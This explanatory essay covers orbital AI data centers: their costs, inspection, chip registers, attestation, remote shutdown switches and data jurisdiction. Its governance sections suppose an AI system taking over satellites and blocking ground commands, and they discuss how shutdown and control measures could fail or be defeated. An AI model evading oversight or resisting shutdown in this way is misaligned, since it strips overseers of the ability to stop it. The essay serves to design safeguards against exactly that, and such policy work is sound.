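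American companies are more interested in moving ordinary AI work into orbit. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for Starmind and possibly other satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). Nvidia worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin system for space as Kyber Galaxy (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). Google has booked a rocket for its own project, Suncatcher (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026). SpaceX told investors in May that it might deploy orbital data centers as early as 2028, according to Lupi and de Sá e Frade.

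Even if a thousand advanced AI chips were in orbit, which is probably an overestimate, they would make up only 0.005% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

### When orbit might become cheap enough

Orbit is attractive because of its sunlight. In the best orbits, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. The drawback is the cost of getting it there. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compares the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing in both places, assuming $25.6 billion for chips in every case:

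| Location | Launch price per kilogram | Total, $ billion | Without the chips, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, own solar and gas power | | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit | $250 | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit | $100 | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit | $50 | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Launch cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought published the model in May, so the price would have to fall by a factor of 15 for orbit to compete. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. All three cases account for chips that fail and can't be replaced in orbit. If 9% fail each year, 38% will have failed after five years, when the satellite is due for replacement anyway.

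Only SpaceX's Starship seems likely to reach such prices soon. Forethought estimates about $93 per kilogram if each stage flies ten times and $51 if each flies 25 times. When Forethought assessed the rocket, SpaceX had never recovered the upper stage, which is the part that reaches orbit.

On September 28 Starship made its first orbital flight and released its first working satellites, as Boyle reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026). On November 14 the launch tower caught an upper stage returning from orbit, 22.5 hours after liftoff, according to Boyle's *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026). It was the first such catch, so no upper stage had yet flown twice. SpaceX still has to find out how well the heat shield survived and how much repair a stage needs between flights.

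The catch makes Forethought's faster scenario, with a rapidly reusable Starship by 2027, more plausible. But the launch price remains very uncertain. Forethought estimates $475 per kilogram for a Starship that flies only once. In July Deutsche Bank estimated $4,933 for early flights that lose the upper stage, falling to $398 with partial reuse and $170 with full reuse. *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, reports the bank's figures.

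Deutsche Bank expects computing in orbit, excluding chips, to cost 1.2 times as much as computing on the ground in 2029 and less by 2032. It is more optimistic than Forethought partly because it estimates non-chip costs on the ground at $21.5 billion, compared with Forethought's $12 billion. Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power plants over 20 years, while the bank appears to count it all in the first five. Forethought's method is fairer because a building outlasts several generations of chips.

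Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is more cautious. In *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability* (Turyshev, 2026), he calculates that building and launching the satellite can cost no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram in total for an orbital data center to be viable. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. He considers processing data from space a credible early use, which fits the Chinese plans. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a series of papers in which he returned to the subject.

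Early orbital data centers would mostly run trained AI models, because each request can go to a different satellite. Training a leading model is harder, because today's laser links between satellites are far too slow to keep the chips synchronized. Google hopes to solve this by flying satellites close together, and Starcloud by docking modules to a large station, but neither has done it yet.

Forethought expects no meaningful share of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, and this still seems reasonable after the November catch. The US government currently allows 145 Starship launches a year, which would carry about half a gigawatt of computing. Companies may build 100 gigawatts on the ground by 2030. Governments therefore probably have a few years to decide on rules.

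### What governments would lose

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, assumes that orbital computing will become cheap enough to be practical and asks how this would affect governments. On the ground, a county can refuse a data center a building permit, a utility can disconnect it, and soldiers can enter it in an emergency. These controls don't work on a satellite, because it needs no building permit, generates its own electricity, and can't be entered by soldiers.

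Leicht accepts that American satellites would remain subject to American law, but he doubts that the government could enforce that law if a company ignored it, or if an AI system took over the satellites and stopped responding. The government would then have to shoot down its own industry's satellites or hope the company still obeyed the courts.

He also expects fewer places to have power over AI companies. California, New York, the European Union and any county with a data center can now put some pressure on them. If computing moved to orbit, much of that influence would pass to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FCC and the few places with launch pads. One of those places is Starbase, Texas, a town of about 500 residents whose mayor is a SpaceX executive.

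Local governments would lose the most control if computing moved to orbit. By mid-2025, local resistance had blocked or delayed American data center projects worth $98 billion, according to an industry estimate that Forethought cites. People who live near a launch site can object to the rockets, but there are very few launch sites, and one largely belongs to the company that launches from it.

A government that could not cut the power to computers in orbit could still block the launches that replace them. Suppose a constellation's satellites are evenly spread in age, work for five years each and lose 9% of their chips a year. Without new launches, the constellation would lose 24% of its computing capacity in the first year and 46% within two years. That would ruin a business, but it would be too slow to stop a dangerous computation within a week.

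Police cannot board a satellite, but they can enter its control room on the ground. Officials could command the satellite to switch off if they had the codes and it still accepted them. They could also close ground stations, though Leicht points out that a backup station elsewhere could take over. Losing its stations would quickly disrupt a company that sells answers to millions of users, whereas a secret training run needs little contact with the ground until it is finished.

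| Measure | Time to take effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the company to stop | Hours | The company refuses or has lost control |
| Taking over the control room | Hours to days | The satellites obey commands from elsewhere |
| Closing ground stations | Hours to days | Stations in other countries take over |
| Stopping launches | Years | Another country launches the replacements |
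| Withholding new chips | Years | The owner has a stockpile or another supplier |

Several measures besides the two Leicht offers, a court order and a missile, would work against a company that wants to stay in business. But he is right about an emergency that lasts hours, because every fast measure depends on a person or a system obeying commands.

Orbit also has one advantage for outsiders, because a state would find it much harder to hide a large data center there than in a warehouse. Outsiders have not located most of the AI chips on the ground, while telescopes and radar can follow every large satellite. An expert told CBS News that orbital data centers would be visible "from everybody's backyard" (CBS News, *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*).

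If computing moved to orbit, most countries would mainly lose bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates can now offer American companies land and electricity in exchange for access to AI, but the offer is worth less if those companies can compute in orbit instead. Leicht suggests that countries such as Norway, New Zealand and Canada could offer launch sites, since their coasts suit launches to the sunniest orbits. As launching states, they would share liability for damage, which would give them good reason to inspect what they launched.

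### Inspection before launch and a register of chips

Inspectors can open a satellite only before launch. The licensing government could inspect it alone or admit foreign inspectors, as the Soviet Union proposed in 1988. Inspectors could count the chips, look for undeclared antennas and check that any shutdown device was in place.

The results of a pre-launch inspection would stay valid for longer than those of an inspection on the ground. A data center's owner can bring in new chips after the inspectors leave, but no one currently services computing satellites in orbit. The software can still change, so an inspection would establish what the hardware could do but not how it would later be used. Forethought, for example, suggests launching satellites without an AI model and sending the model up later, to protect it from theft on the ground.

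A full Starmind fleet would need about 200,000 new satellites a year, far too many for inspectors to open each one. Checking a few hundred at random would probably catch a violation that affected 1% of the new satellites, but would almost certainly miss a single specially built one. Inspectors could abuse their access by copying a design or planting a fault that the owner could never repair, and a government could use inspections to delay a foreign competitor's launch.

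The state of registry could record the findings in the UN register, which currently requires no information about computers aboard a spacecraft. A better entry would give the number and type of chips and the electrical power available to them, and would name each computer's owner and whoever can switch it off. Other governments could add up the entries to see how much computing each state had in orbit, and compare them with chip manufacturers' sales.

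The state of registry could leave out its military satellites, and entries can arrive years late, as the one for Kepler's first satellite did. A complete list would also help an attacker choose targets.

The European Union may soon be able to put pressure on satellite owners. Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe a draft EU Space Act under which companies that do the first processing of data from space could provide those data in the EU only if they came from satellites in the Union's register. The text may still change, and it is unclear whether an AI model's answer would count as such data. But the EU could make access to its market depend on a register that also included chips.

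### Signed reports from the hardware

After launch, outsiders would have to rely partly on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret built-in key to sign a report on, for example, the software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, a JURIST commentary by the lawyer Vishal Sharma, proposes that international law require orbital hardware to prove continuously that it is obeying privacy law, because a regulator cannot board a satellite. This is more than the technology can do. A chip can confirm which program it is running, but deciding whether that program had a lawful reason to use someone's medical records takes legal judgment.

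Attestation would be somewhat safer in orbit, because an owner who wanted to extract a chip's secret key in a laboratory would have to do it before launch. If inspectors sealed the chips at the factory and checked the seals at the launch pad, forging an attestation would be much harder.

A missing report would be hard to interpret, though. With 100,000 chips in orbit and a 9% annual failure rate, about 25 would fail every day, and a cheat could claim that a working chip had failed. One remedy is to require the satellite to permanently disconnect any chip that stops reporting.

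Whoever creates the keys would have considerable power. If Nvidia created them, governments would depend on a company that sells to the operators they want to check. If the US government created them, China would suspect false signatures. Several parties could each sign part of a report, so that none could forge a whole report alone. Even genuine reports could reveal how busy a company was and what kind of work it did, so they should contain only what the agreement requires.

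### Observation from the ground or from a nearby satellite

Any state with good telescopes can observe a satellite without the owner's permission, and the size of the solar panels limits how much computing they can power. In Turyshev's reference design, one megawatt for computing takes 5,640 square meters of panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators, which shed heat. A satellite with 564 square meters of panels could run about 100 kilowatts of computing, enough for roughly 100 H100s. If its owner had registered only ten H100s, other governments would have good reason to question the registration.

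Heat would show whether the computers were running, but not what they were calculating. A radiator probably warms and cools too slowly to reveal the regular changes in power use during AI training that a power meter may detect at a data center on the ground.

A satellite that flew close could see more. The American defense company Anduril launched one in July 2026 to demonstrate tracking and identifying objects in space, according to Biesecker's *First Anduril Satellite On Orbit is for Space Domain Awareness* (2026). Close approaches can look threatening because a satellite that can approach another to inspect it can also damage it. Forethought notes that China, Russia and the United States are all developing spacecraft that could do either. States could reduce the danger by announcing approaches and agreeing on a minimum distance.

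### Remote shutdown

An operator can normally switch off the computers on its own satellites. Leicht wants governments to have that ability too, before enough computing is in orbit to be dangerous. He also suggests a dead man's switch, which stops the computers unless they keep receiving permission to continue. This would work even if an AI system blocked all commands from the ground.

A remote shutdown may be easier to build for a satellite than for a data center. All the satellite's electricity comes from its own panels and batteries, so the builder could put a small controller with a separate antenna between them and the chips, and nobody could rewire it after launch. The chips would then not need built-in off-switches, which Ansari thinks still require research.

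A permission that lasts only a day could let a ground station fault interrupt a hospital's service by the next morning, but one that lasts a month could give a runaway system a month to work. An enemy might also try to stop the computers by jamming the signal that carries the permissions. In 2026 Iranian jamming caused Starlink to lose more than 80% of its data packets. But a permission is a very short message, and only one copy has to arrive. If 80% of packets are lost at random, the chance that all thirty attempts fail is about 1 in 800.

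Governments could not use the shutdown system to learn about past calculations, but they could test it by letting the permission lapse on a few randomly chosen satellites and watching whether the radiators cooled.

The holder of the switch could easily misuse it. A government might cut off a foreign newspaper, or threaten to cut off a whole country during a trade dispute. Leicht warns against creating the system in a crisis and giving it to a leader with few legal limits. Someone who stole the codes could do as much harm. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe by exploiting one weakness in the ground equipment.

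Five governments could share the switch, with permission renewed only if at least three agreed. Stopping the computers would then take three governments rather than one. The United States and China would probably each resist this for their own satellites. A reasonable first step would be a national switch that a regulator and a judge had to use together, with other governments told whenever they used it.

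### Whose data law applies

The state of registry has jurisdiction over a satellite, and the company operating it remains subject to its home government. Some engineers nonetheless see orbit as a way around conflicts between national data laws. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (Naser, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) misleadingly implies that orbit could offer "jurisdiction-neutral storage".

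Suppose a French bank kept customer records on an American-registered satellite. An American court could order the operator to hand over the records, which European law might forbid. If the processing counted as an international transfer, the bank would need legal safeguards that Lupi and de Sá e Frade think fit poorly with automatic processing in orbit. European rules for financial firms, which may also apply, require contracts for important computing services to let the bank and its supervisors inspect the provider, but inspectors could visit only the control room, not the satellite.

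Cloud companies already face such conflicts on the ground. But French police could seize a server in Paris if the company refused to cooperate, while they could do nothing to the satellite. The JURIST commentary is wrong to call the situation a legal vacuum, but right that no space treaty obliges the United States to enforce India's or Europe's privacy laws. France could still fine the bank, or the operator if it had assets in Europe.

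Under the digital flag state proposal, the law of the country that registers a satellite would take precedence. Countries that register many satellites could make this more acceptable by promising to enforce foreign court orders on matters such as stolen medical records. Without such promises, customers should probably keep sensitive data on the ground.

### If attack is the only way to enforce a limit

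Leicht reluctantly argues that governments may need many more anti-satellite weapons. If a state believed that a rival's orbital computers were about to produce an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, it would want a way to stop them, and the threat of attack might deter the rival from trying. Satellites are exposed and cannot be sheltered in bunkers.

Shooting the satellites down one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. By Leicht's figures, putting one gigawatt of computing in orbit takes about 250 launches of a few dozen satellites each, or 7,500 satellites at 30 per launch. Destroying each with a $30 million interceptor would cost $225 billion in total, more than six times what Forethought expects a gigawatt in orbit to cost once launches are cheap.

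Spreading debris throughout the satellites' altitude would be cheaper than attacking them one by one, but it would also destroy other countries' satellites and could make the region unusable for decades. In a small dispute, a threat to do this would be hard to believe because it would also harm the country making it. In a large dispute, each side might feel pressure to strike before the other's computers finished their work. Microwave weapons could disable a satellite without creating debris, but an attacker would still have to target thousands of satellites.

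An attacker would also lack evidence, because outside observation cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast and no treaty gives states the right to inspect a satellite in orbit. States might therefore go to war over a mistake. Even governments that consider Leicht's scenario unlikely have a strong reason to agree on inspection and shutdown early. A rival that could verify what was in orbit, and had some say over switching it off, would have less reason to build the weapons.

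### What would settle the question

A country could answer much of Leicht's argument within its own jurisdiction by requiring inspection and a working remote shutdown as conditions of a launch license. The conditions that news reports describe for Starmind concern radio, debris and deadlines. SpaceX must return to the FCC before using the four higher altitude bands, which gives the United States an opportunity to ask for more conditions.

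The FCC may not be the right agency to require a shutdown device, because its authority over satellites comes from their use of radio. The FAA might be able to require one, since it already reviews payloads before launch and can block any that threaten national security or public safety. A clear law from Congress would be safer, because a company could challenge either agency in court.

The government should first try to defeat the device. It could pay for a dozen satellites and let the operator's engineers try to keep the computers running after their permission expires, while outside observers watch from the ground. A second trial could test whether foreign inspectors can count the chips before launch without learning how to copy the satellite. If China and the United States ran these trials for each other, they would find out whether control can extend beyond the state of registry.

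Satellites launched before such a rule could not be fitted with a switch later, but they would not last long. If SpaceX started launching in 2028 and the rule took effect in 2030, most of the satellites without a switch would be out of service by 2035.
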